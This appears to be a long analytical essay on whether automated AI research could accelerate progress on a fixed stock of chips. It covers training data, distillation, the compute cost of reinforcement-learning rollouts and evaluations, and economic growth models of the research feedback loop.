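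Better training data can also contain borrowed compute, but it doesn't have to. A developer can remove duplicates, spam and badly copied web pages with simple rules, and train small models to see which rules help. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks most improvements in pretraining data are of this kind. In an interview that MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* quotes, Greenblatt gives the example of moving from the public dataset OpenWebText to the newer FineWeb, an improvement "you can study with some GPUs" without paying human experts. No strong model is needed for such filtering, and the frontier run can use the cleaner data too, so both a_e and a_f rise. (Some filters help large models less, in which case a_e rises more.)

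At the other extreme, a strong model writes the data. To teach Qwen3 to reason, the developers used an older model with 72 billion parameters to remove problems that were too easy or hard to check. A second model wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and people checked the cases where it kept failing. Training on the solutions that remained after filtering was distillation through a dataset. Other methods fall between the extremes. For example, a strong model can grade a sample of web pages, and a small program that needs little compute can learn to imitate its grades and filter the rest.

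A finished dataset works like a teacher model's stored outputs, because the developer spends compute on it once and can use it in every experiment. Making the dataset can still take a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team used 4.9 million chip-hours for synthetic data.

Data written by last year's best model should help a small test model more than it helps this year's frontier model, which has less to learn from it. But older models can still help train a stronger one. Qwen3's developers trained their flagship models, too, on reasoning data that older models had helped produce. The older models only had to recognize suitable problems and solve some of them some of the time, because people and automatic checks then selected which data to use. For this reason, a_f gains more from synthetic data than from direct imitation of a teacher.

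### How much past progress came from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. Millidge attributes the difference to training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Spending on data also supports this view, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as Millidge could tell.

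Millidge admits that this is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. The small experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website did roughly that. Data contributed more than model recipes, which supports Millidge's view.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho is less sure, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Ho and coauthors once tried to split language model progress into its sources, and most of it seemed to come from using data more efficiently. But small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

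Even if Millidge is right, the kind of data responsible matters. Millidge emphasizes questions and sample answers written by paid experts, and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips couldn't simply copy those experts. Greenblatt thinks filtering and AI labor contributed much more, and automated researchers could do more of both. Some of the progress may also be narrower than it looks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on material nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

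### How fast smaller models catch up

Distillation and better data help later models reach an earlier model's level with less compute. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, Scher took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of these lines gives a 60-fold fall per year, and the median gives 16-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold.

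These figures are very uncertain because each line depends on a few models. The rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The compute figures mostly leave out the later stages of training and the compute used for the teacher models. Newer models also do more computation before they answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has moved to running the model. And developers may have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind.

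Scher checked the result against two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better with about 11 times less compute (7.8 × 10²³ operations against 8.6 × 10²⁴). But Alibaba distilled it from larger models. If the teacher was the largest Qwen3 model, which uses 22 billion parameters per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, pretraining it took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding those to the student's total reduces the saving from 11-fold to about 1.6-fold.

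That is too harsh, because the teacher had other students and other uses. This distillation also took place in the later stages of training, and the two models were about equally good before then, so most of the 11-fold saving must have come from something else, probably better pretraining data.

The catch-up rate is the right one to use for experiments that need a model of fixed ability, such as one that can reason as well as last year's best. Scher stresses that it is a much weaker guide to how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed number of chips. Even the catch-up rate would probably fall if the number of chips stopped growing. The teacher models of 2023 to 2025 were trained while frontier runs were growing rapidly, and without more chips, new teachers could improve only as fast as their algorithms and data.

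### Whether a shortage of good data would stop acceleration

If better data produced much of the past progress, automated research might stall when the supply of such data runs out. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson concludes that data would slow the acceleration but not end it. He worries least about the amount of data, because software progress also reduces how much data a model needs, and researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment.

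Data quality is a bigger problem. Until now companies have mostly improved their data toward the level of the best human experts, by filtering out bad text or paying specialists to demonstrate their work. Once models are better than the specialists, further improvement requires better examples than any that exist. Models could produce these by reasoning for a long time about each example, or by generating hard problems with answers that are easy to check, but Davidson expects both to be harder than copying experts.

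New methods would also have less written about them than old ones. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. If automated researchers replaced the Transformer with a new design, the next model would learn much less about that design from a few papers. Developers would have to generate many examples or find ways for models to learn from fewer, and Davidson calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

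Davidson argues that these data problems slow every step by about the same factor, so later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. Suppose the first large improvement would have taken four months and the second one month. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

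The weak point is the assumption that the factor stays the same. Neither step can draw on human experts, but better-than-human data may still take more compute to produce at some levels than at others. If each improvement requires models to think much longer about every example, the extra compute has to come from other uses of the same fixed set of chips. If the first step took 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration.

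Davidson also concedes that forecasts based on past software progress, including his own, are too aggressive if much of that progress came from data improvements that will become harder to make. He replies that data in many areas is already close to the level of human experts, and progress there may not have slowed. If it hasn't, the effect on the forecasts is probably small.

Another objection, from a reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter, is that acceleration may be impossible until AI systems can learn from few examples about as well as people, because good judgment about research has to keep up with a changing field. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* similarly says that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn more from a given amount of data. Davidson expects automated researchers to find them fairly quickly, since human brains show that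 such learning is possible. But he agrees that models will probably still be worse at it than people when the acceleration begins, which is when they would need this ability to master their own inventions.

Finding better data also takes experiments, because researchers have to train models on a new dataset to know whether it is better. Mid-training and data mixing took about 35% of Olmo 3's development hours.

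## Rollouts and evaluations, which training gains do not make cheaper

Besides training, experiments on reasoning and agents use a lot of compute for inference, the same work a model does for customers. The model has to attempt thousands of problems during reinforcement learning and a set of test problems in an evaluation. A better optimizer can reduce the compute needed for training, but it doesn't make these attempts shorter.

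### One step of reinforcement learning

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Khatri and colleagues used 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, so their model wrote 768 solutions per step, which a program checked. The updated model has to write new solutions for the next step, because the old ones show how an earlier version behaved.

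Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed this loop on 32 Nvidia GB200 chips with a reasoning model of 8 billion parameters. An average step took 185 seconds. Writing solutions took 134 seconds (72%), and the training update took 31. Most of the rest went into recalculating the probability of every generated token, which the update needs.

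Scoring usually takes little time. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that it took 5% of the training step's time for mathematics problems and 13% for programming problems, where a computer has to run each solution. Rollouts took 66% to 72%.

### Why rollouts take so long

A training update can process all the tokens of a finished solution together, but the model has to generate them one at a time. As in serving customers, rereading the parameters for each token leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. According to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), even doubling the number of chips speeds up rollouts by at most a factor of 1.2.

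The slowest attempt also holds up the others. In Gao's tests, three quarters of the responses had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 16,000, 25 to 32 times the median. At a hypothetical 100 tokens a second for each response, most would be finished after 11 seconds and the longest after 160. The update can't start until then, so chips that finish early have to wait. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that for 30% to 80% of the rollout time in its tests, only eight or fewer responses were unfinished, at most one for every two chips.

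Rollouts therefore take a larger share of the time when responses are longer. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured a share of 49% with fairly short responses and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) found shares of 84% for code and 91% for mathematics with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more.

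Agents add another delay because they have to wait for the results of their actions, such as running a program's tests. *PEARL* (2026) trained an agent to fix software bugs, and rollouts took 82% of the time even though they had four times as many chips as training did.

These are shares of time from different systems, some of them poorly optimized. GPU-hours are a more direct measure. In the Olmo 3 project, rollouts took 910,000 of the 1.41 million GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning, or 64%.

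### How much compute a comparison of methods needs

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. That would have been enough for only 25 runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, the size of their longer tests.

Much shorter runs would not have been enough. The S-shaped curves fitted better without roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and some good choices looked bad early on. Raising the limit on response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens and using larger batches of problems both slowed the model's progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A developer that saved compute by testing only short responses in short runs would have rejected both changes.

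Random variation also means that small improvements take repeated runs to detect. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in numerical precision that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 was easy to detect, but a single run could not reliably show an improvement from 0.60 to 0.61. Running each side of that comparison four times, at 16,000 GPU-hours a run, would take 128,000 GPU-hours.

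The curves did help the team predict the rest of a run. Besides predicting from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model and predicted its results up to 45,000. A developer could use such curves to stop an unpromising run early, but each prediction still used at least a third of the run's compute.

Measuring progress also took many rollouts. After every 100 training steps, the team had the model attempt 1,000 other problems 16 times each. These 16,000 attempts added about a fifth to the 76,800 rollouts that 100 standard steps produce for training.

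### What evaluations cost

The cost of an evaluation is

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Evaluation takes little compute in many pretraining experiments, because researchers measure the loss on a sample of text that the model only has to read. Tests of reasoning take more because the model has to generate answers, which are often long. Olmo 3's developers allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and tested each problem from the AIME mathematics competition 32 times. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that evaluations took 10% to 20% of their compute while they were working out how to train the 7-billion-parameter model to reason.

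Agents use even more tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. The average attempt used about 115,000 tokens and cost about $1.84, or about $16 per million tokens.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article, collects the costs of this and other evaluations:

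| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Cost of testing one model or agent once |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | $8–2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide partly because models' prices differ by a factor of more than 100, and partly because the software that connects a model to its tools affects how many tokens it uses. On one web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. These costs are based on customer prices, whereas a developer testing its own model pays only for the chips.

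MLE-Bench and PaperBench also use compute that better training methods won't automatically reduce. The agent being tested trains its own models within a fixed amount of chip time, which for MLE-Bench is 24 hours per competition, or 1,800 GPU-hours in total. If training became twice as efficient, the agent could do more in that time, but the test would take just as long.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results call for some caution. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified three errors in the leaderboard, and the maintainers reproduced and disclosed them. The paper also warns that a cost can look plausible even when software has counted a model call twice.

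### How many attempts a small improvement needs

Suppose an agent completes half of its attempts and a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes it better. The researcher accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The usual formula for the number of attempts with each version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

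Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. To detect an improvement from 50% to 52%, n is 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800. The last column below uses the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt:

| New success rate | Attempts with each version | Cost of testing both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 385 | $1,400 |
| 55% | 1,560 | $5,700 |
| 52% | 9,800 | $36,000 |
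| 51% | 39,200 | $144,000 |

Detecting a two-point improvement would therefore cost nearly as much as the whole leaderboard did. This calculation assumes independent attempts, but the researcher could use fewer by giving both versions the same tasks. If the two versions had the same result on 80% of the tasks, about 3,900 tasks would be enough.

But most agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. Running 50 tasks 78 times each also gives 3,900 attempts, but it shows only which version is better at those 50 tasks. The attempts test just one trained model from each method, so if training results vary from run to run, as in Khatri's experiments, the researcher also has to repeat the training.

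Some tests are much less noisy. *Olmo 3* reports that scores from repeated evaluations typically have a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.22 points on the much larger MMLU. With the same error rates, detecting a one-point difference between two models would take about 35 runs of GPQA per model but only one of MMLU.

### Whether inference's share is rising

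Khatri and colleagues cite company statements that the compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used just under 4% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold from that level and pretraining compute stayed the same, reinforcement learning would take about 27% of the total. Rollouts, at 70% of reinforcement learning compute, would then take about a fifth of all training compute.

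These figures are for released models, and the mix could be different for experiments. In the Olmo 3 project, rollouts took only 12% of all development hours because pretraining and mid-training took so many. Evaluations also seem to be taking more compute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) described tests of models' security skills as becoming too expensive because larger tests use ever more compute. The share of compute used for rollouts and evaluations is probably rising, but no public figure shows how large it is across a leading company's experiments.

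### What a tenfold training gain is worth

Suppose an experiment takes 100 units of compute, 40 for training and 60 for rollouts and evaluations. If training becomes ten times as efficient and nothing else changes, the experiment takes 4 + 60 = 64 units, so the same compute allows only 1.56 times as many experiments. Even if training took no compute, the 60 units of inference would limit that increase to 1.67 times. At the 1.6-fold yearly rate for small training runs, a tenfold gain in training efficiency takes about five years.

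The example understates the savings from some training gains. A better recipe often lets a smaller model reach the same ability, and a smaller model takes less compute to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a model that needs a tenth of the training compute would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters. If it used as many tokens as the old model, inference would fall from 60 units to 19, and the whole experiment would take 23 units, about 4.4 times less compute than before. But a gain that only reduces the compute needed to train the same model would still leave the total at 64 units.

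A better pretrained model may also need less reinforcement learning. In Khatri's study, the mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. The mixture-of-experts model was larger and took more compute to pretrain, but a developer can pretrain it once and use copies in many experiments.

Better reinforcement learning methods can also reduce both parts. If a method reaches the same score in half as many steps, the model writes half as many rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the total compute needed to reach a given quality, because reducing the compute per step doesn't help if the model then needs more steps. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compared had reported gains in both the compute used to produce rollouts and the amount the model learned from them.

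The savings also depend on the mix of experiments. If everything except rollouts in Olmo 3's development had become ten times as efficient, total compute use would have fallen by a factor of about 4.8. A company that mostly works on agents would save much less.

### Making rollouts cheaper

Much of the waste in reinforcement learning comes from chips sitting idle. Asynchronous systems keep them busy by having the model write new solutions while it trains on earlier ones. Some solutions then come from an outdated version of the model, which can make training less stable. The best version Khatri and colleagues tried let training run up to eight steps ahead of the model writing the solutions. It reached about the same performance ceiling as a more common asynchronous method, with less compute.

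A developer can avoid outdated solutions by starting the training calculations as soon as all the attempts at a problem are finished. In tests, *RolloutPipe* (2026) used this approach to reduce the share of time that training chips spent waiting from about half to between 14% and 33%.

Other systems reduce the delay caused by the longest responses. Gao's team started 25% more problems than each step needed, with 25% more attempts at each, and kept the ones that finished first. They queued the unfinished problems and ran them together in a later step, so that difficult problems would not disappear from training. With several other improvements, this made training 2 to 2.6 times as fast as with a widely used system. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) stopped the remaining attempts at a problem once enough had finished, and moved slow ones to less busy chips. This shortened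 training steps by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks.

Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next tokens, speeds up writing without changing the probabilities of the main model's possible answers. Iso's team used it to make rollouts 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. But the other stages took as long as before, so whole steps were only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. Guessing seven tokens at once instead of three made rollouts slower, and their reasoning model's rollouts were slower than with no guessing at all, because checking the wrong guesses took too long.

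*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports a larger gain in large-scale training. Rollouts were about twice as fast and the whole process was 1.7 times as fast, which by Amdahl's law means rollouts had taken about 82% of the training time before the speedup. The draft model has to keep learning as the main model changes, or its predictions become less accurate.

A developer can't simply multiply these gains. When Iso's team added speculative decoding to an asynchronous system, it sped up the steps by only 1.24 times, because the system had already hidden much of the rollout time. Gains from eliminating waiting are also limited. If chips are idle half the time, perfect scheduling can at most double their output. Gains from faster kernels are likewise limited by the chips' peak speed.

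Choosing problems more carefully avoids wasted rollouts. The model learns nothing from a problem when its 16 attempts all succeed or all fail. If it solves a problem on 90% of its attempts, all 16 succeed 19% of the time, and if it solves it on 99%, all 16 succeed 85% of the time. Khatri's team therefore stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which also raised the ceiling.

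Shorter reasoning saves tokens in every rollout. The same team interrupted responses that reached a set length and told the model to give its final answer. But their experiments with longer limits suggest that cutting responses short can limit how well the model can eventually perform, so a developer may save compute on a test but get a worse model.

### Making evaluations cheaper

Many ordinary benchmarks have more questions than researchers need, because many of the questions give almost the same information about a model. Hugging Face describes a study that cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

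Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied eight of them, including seven from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One method it tested keeps only the tasks that earlier agents completed 30% to 70% of the time, because tasks that nearly every agent completes or fails don't help distinguish between agents. According to Hugging Face, this cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little effect on the ranking. Many agent benchmarks have only 50 to 100 tasks, and each attempt can go wrong in many places, so a few tasks can't give a reliable score.

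A small test set is also better at ranking very different models than at detecting the effect of one new method. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. That may be precise enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to detect an improvement of 1 or 2 points. A sensible compromise is to test every idea on a small set and use the full test only for those that look promising.

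### Falling prices and harder tests

In 2025 Cottier and coauthors at Epoch AI found that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. They warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

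These figures are prices per token, so they don't account for newer models often writing more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the price of running whole benchmarks, using data from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

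Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the inference cost of a fixed capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The essay predicts that the decline will eventually slow, because very small models may never be good general agents, even after distillation.

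The price of a product falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability, because products keep getting better. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices took 1.1 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which is a fall of only about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year.

Researchers testing the newest model usually can't benefit from the faster decline in the price of a given score. If no earlier model could reach the new model's score, there is no old price to compare with. Researchers may also keep raising the model's token limit until its score stops improving, because they want to know the best it can do. METR (2026) describes this as a common way to report results and distinguishes it from measuring the cost of a fixed score. In Gundlach's data, the price of a given score fell quickly, but the cost of running benchmarks stayed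 level or rose because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can't benefit from cheaper hardware, so the relevant rate is the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Suppose the experiment with 40 units of training and 60 of inference keeps the same tasks and needs a model of the same ability. If training efficiency improves 1.6-fold in a year and inference efficiency threefold, the experiment takes 25 + 20 = 45 units a year later, and the compute needed for inference falls faster than the compute needed for training.

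Now suppose the researchers want to test longer tasks each year. The length of tasks agents can complete has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of tokens grows in proportion, inference takes 66 units instead of 20, and the whole experiment takes 91. A year of progress in both training and inference would then reduce the compute the experiment needs by only 9%.

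## Whether the loop can sustain acceleration on fixed hardware

Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor or hardware. Each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers make the easy discoveries first. Most models of this start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is research effort. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and if λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

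growth rate of A = F^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, just to keep the growth rate where it was.

### How fast research effort would grow

Once AI systems do all the research, better algorithms also increase research effort. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so labor grows in proportion to A. If it makes training more efficient instead, the developer gets more capable researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that this is equivalent to the same proportional increase in numbers, which they admit is questionable.

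The automated workforce would be very large from the start. By one estimate, OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the token count per researcher is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will take no more compute to run than today's models and that no chips are used to serve customers. Even so, compute for experiments would probably run short long before labor did.

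Chan and colleagues leave experiments out of their equation for simplicity. Whitfill and Wu include research compute but hold it fixed. Neither model lets the number of useful experiments grow as algorithms improve, but it is easy to add. On fixed chips, labor L grows as A and the number of useful experiments N grows as A^(1−κ), where κ is the required-size exponent. The result of this extension depends on how labor and experiments combine:

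| How labor and experiments combine | Research effort grows as | Progress accelerates if | The same condition when κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They substitute easily | A | λ > β | λ > β |
| Cobb-Douglas product | A^(1−γκ) | λ(1−γκ) > β | λ(1−γ) > β |
| They are strong complements | A^(1−κ) | λ(1−κ) > β | 0 > β |

The Cobb-Douglas product is the usual middle case, in which neither input can replace the other completely but more of either always helps:

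F = L^(1−γ) · N^γ

The weight on experiments is γ, so 1% more of them raises effort by γ%. With A for labor and A^(1−κ) for experiments, effort is A^(1−γ) · A^(γ(1−κ)) = A^(1−γκ). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ(1−γκ) − β), so it rises with A only if that exponent is positive.

If labor and experiments are strong complements, the scarcer input determines total effort. As long as κ is above 0, experiments grow more slowly than labor, so effort eventually grows only as fast as experiments do. If the two are easy substitutes, effort grows as fast as labor, the more plentiful input.

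The last column contains Whitfill and Wu's three conditions, which they write in terms of φ = 1 − β. The condition for complements, β < 0, would require ideas to get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

At the other extreme, when κ is 0, useful tests never have to get larger, and all three conditions become λ > β. Whether labor can replace experiments then makes no difference, because labor and the number of experiments grow equally fast. This is the strongest form of Davidson's argument about the number of experiments.

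### What κ would have to be

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from estimates for three subfields of AI research. With these values, progress accelerates only if κ is below about 0.56 in the Cobb-Douglas case with γ at 0.5, and below about 0.28 in the case with strong complements.

How strongly progress accelerates matters too. The next table uses the same values to show how long each doubling of A takes compared with the one before:

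| κ | Easy substitutes | Cobb-Douglas, γ = 0.5 | Strong complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 86% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 97% | 124% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 110% | 158% |
| 1 | 76% | 124% | 201% |

The top row is the case Chan and colleagues calculate, which starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Efficiency has risen a few hundredfold by then.

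In the Cobb-Douglas column, a κ of 0.25 lengthens those 17 months to about 29 and requires a 45,000-fold gain in efficiency. With a κ of 0.5, progress still accelerates in the model, but too slowly for anyone to notice. The tenfold speedup takes 12 years and requires a gain of about 10²⁵, far above 10¹⁶, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for how much software efficiency could improve.

Barnett's data gave a rough κ of 0.78, with a range of 0.66 to 0.89, all of it above both thresholds. At 0.78, progress accelerates only if the weight of experiments, γ, is below about 0.36. Economists often estimate such weights from spending, since a cost-minimizing company spends on each input in proportion to its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds were a fair guide to γ, κ would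 have to be below about 0.42 for progress to accelerate.

These calculations also assume that every gain helps experiments as much as it helps the frontier run. Historically, pretraining efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, the number of useful experiments grows only as A^(0.44−κ), where A is now efficiency at the frontier. With γ at 0.5, progress would then be right at the threshold even if κ were 0. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for fixed hardware, because much of the gap between the two rates came from growing compute.

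### How uncertain the returns to research are

All the thresholds for κ depend on one ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. If r is 1.4, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency 1.4 times, which is a 2.6-fold gain. In terms of r, the Cobb-Douglas condition is r(1 − γκ) > 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of the three subfields. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. With γ at 0.5, κ would have to be below 0.33 for progress to accelerate if r is 1.2, or below 0.95 if r is 1.9. If r is below 1, as two of the three intervals allow, progress fades even when tests never have to grow, while an r above 2 means it accelerates even when tests have to grow in step with the frontier.

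The average λ of 1.40 is itself suspect, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu take λ to be at most 1, as does the philosopher Toby Ord in a similar model. Lowering λ to 1 and β in proportion leaves the thresholds for κ unchanged, but the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17.

A more serious problem is that Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, although compute was also growing quickly in those years. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only researchers gives an r of ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. But if experiment compute also triples and contributes half of the effort, total effort grows 2.45-fold a year, and r is only 1.23. Chan and colleagues also expect r to be lower on fixed hardware, because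 some past gains needed growing compute.

Counting authors can also make estimates of r too low or too high, depending on how fast the neighboring fields that contributed ideas were growing. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues add that one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot, so more capable AI could increase effort by more than the model assumes.

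The choice of yearly efficiency gain matters at least as much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argued earlier that r is probably above 1. They started from one estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled every eight months, and another that the cost of running them halved about every four. The first left out improvements after pretraining, and the second included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose the midpoint, six months, as the doubling time for both training and running efficiency.

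In the essay on software progress, Epoch AI's Anson Ho agrees that some analyses of the loop assumed too low a rate of progress, threefold a year. For the same growth in effort, an r of 1.4 based on threefold progress rises to 2.9 at Ho's best guess of tenfold and falls to about 0.5 at the 1.5-fold rate for small-scale pretraining. Ho also thinks scale-dependent gains make an explosion less likely, but does not know which correction is larger.

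### A slowing loop can start fast

Replacing a few thousand researchers with millions would raise the pace of progress at once, even if the acceleration condition fails. The condition determines only whether the pace rises or falls after that.

Suppose automation makes progress ten times as fast as today. In the Cobb-Douglas case with κ = 0.78 and γ = 0.5, the pace would then fall as A^(−0.156), returning to today's level after efficiency had risen about 2.6 million-fold. With strong complements and the same κ, it would fall as A^(−0.70) and return to today's level after a gain of only about 27-fold. Strong complements would also make the initial tenfold speedup less likely, because extra researchers add little when experiments are the limit.

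So how easily labor can replace experiments matters a great deal, even if progress never accelerates by itself. In his note for Forethought, Davidson thinks the answer is probably between the Cobb-Douglas case and mild complements, which means a ρ between −0.2 and 0 in the formula he borrowed from economics. At −0.2, an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress at most 32-fold on a fixed number of experiments. He finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and a limit below 30-fold somewhat implausible.

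If labor and experiments are only mild complements, a fixed number of experiments takes a long time to become a hard limit on research. With ρ at −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor with no more experiments would make research about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times in the Cobb-Douglas case. A hundred-thousandfold increase would make it 20 times as fast, compared with 316 times. The condition for complements in the first table therefore describes the eventual outcome, and research could accelerate for a while before that condition applied.

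### If only experiment compute counts

Whitfill and colleagues use a model at the opposite extreme from Davidson's. In their forecasts of how long a task AI agents can complete, labor has no effect on algorithmic progress at all:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is experiment compute measured in ordinary arithmetic operations, so better algorithms don't increase it. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency does too, and if compute stops growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency gradually falls toward zero.

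With a β of about 1 and a fixed number of chips, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, efficiency rises about 14-fold in five years. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, it would rise about 10,000-fold.

If OpenAI's compute spending follows the company's own projection, in which growth slows from about 2028, then in the model, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

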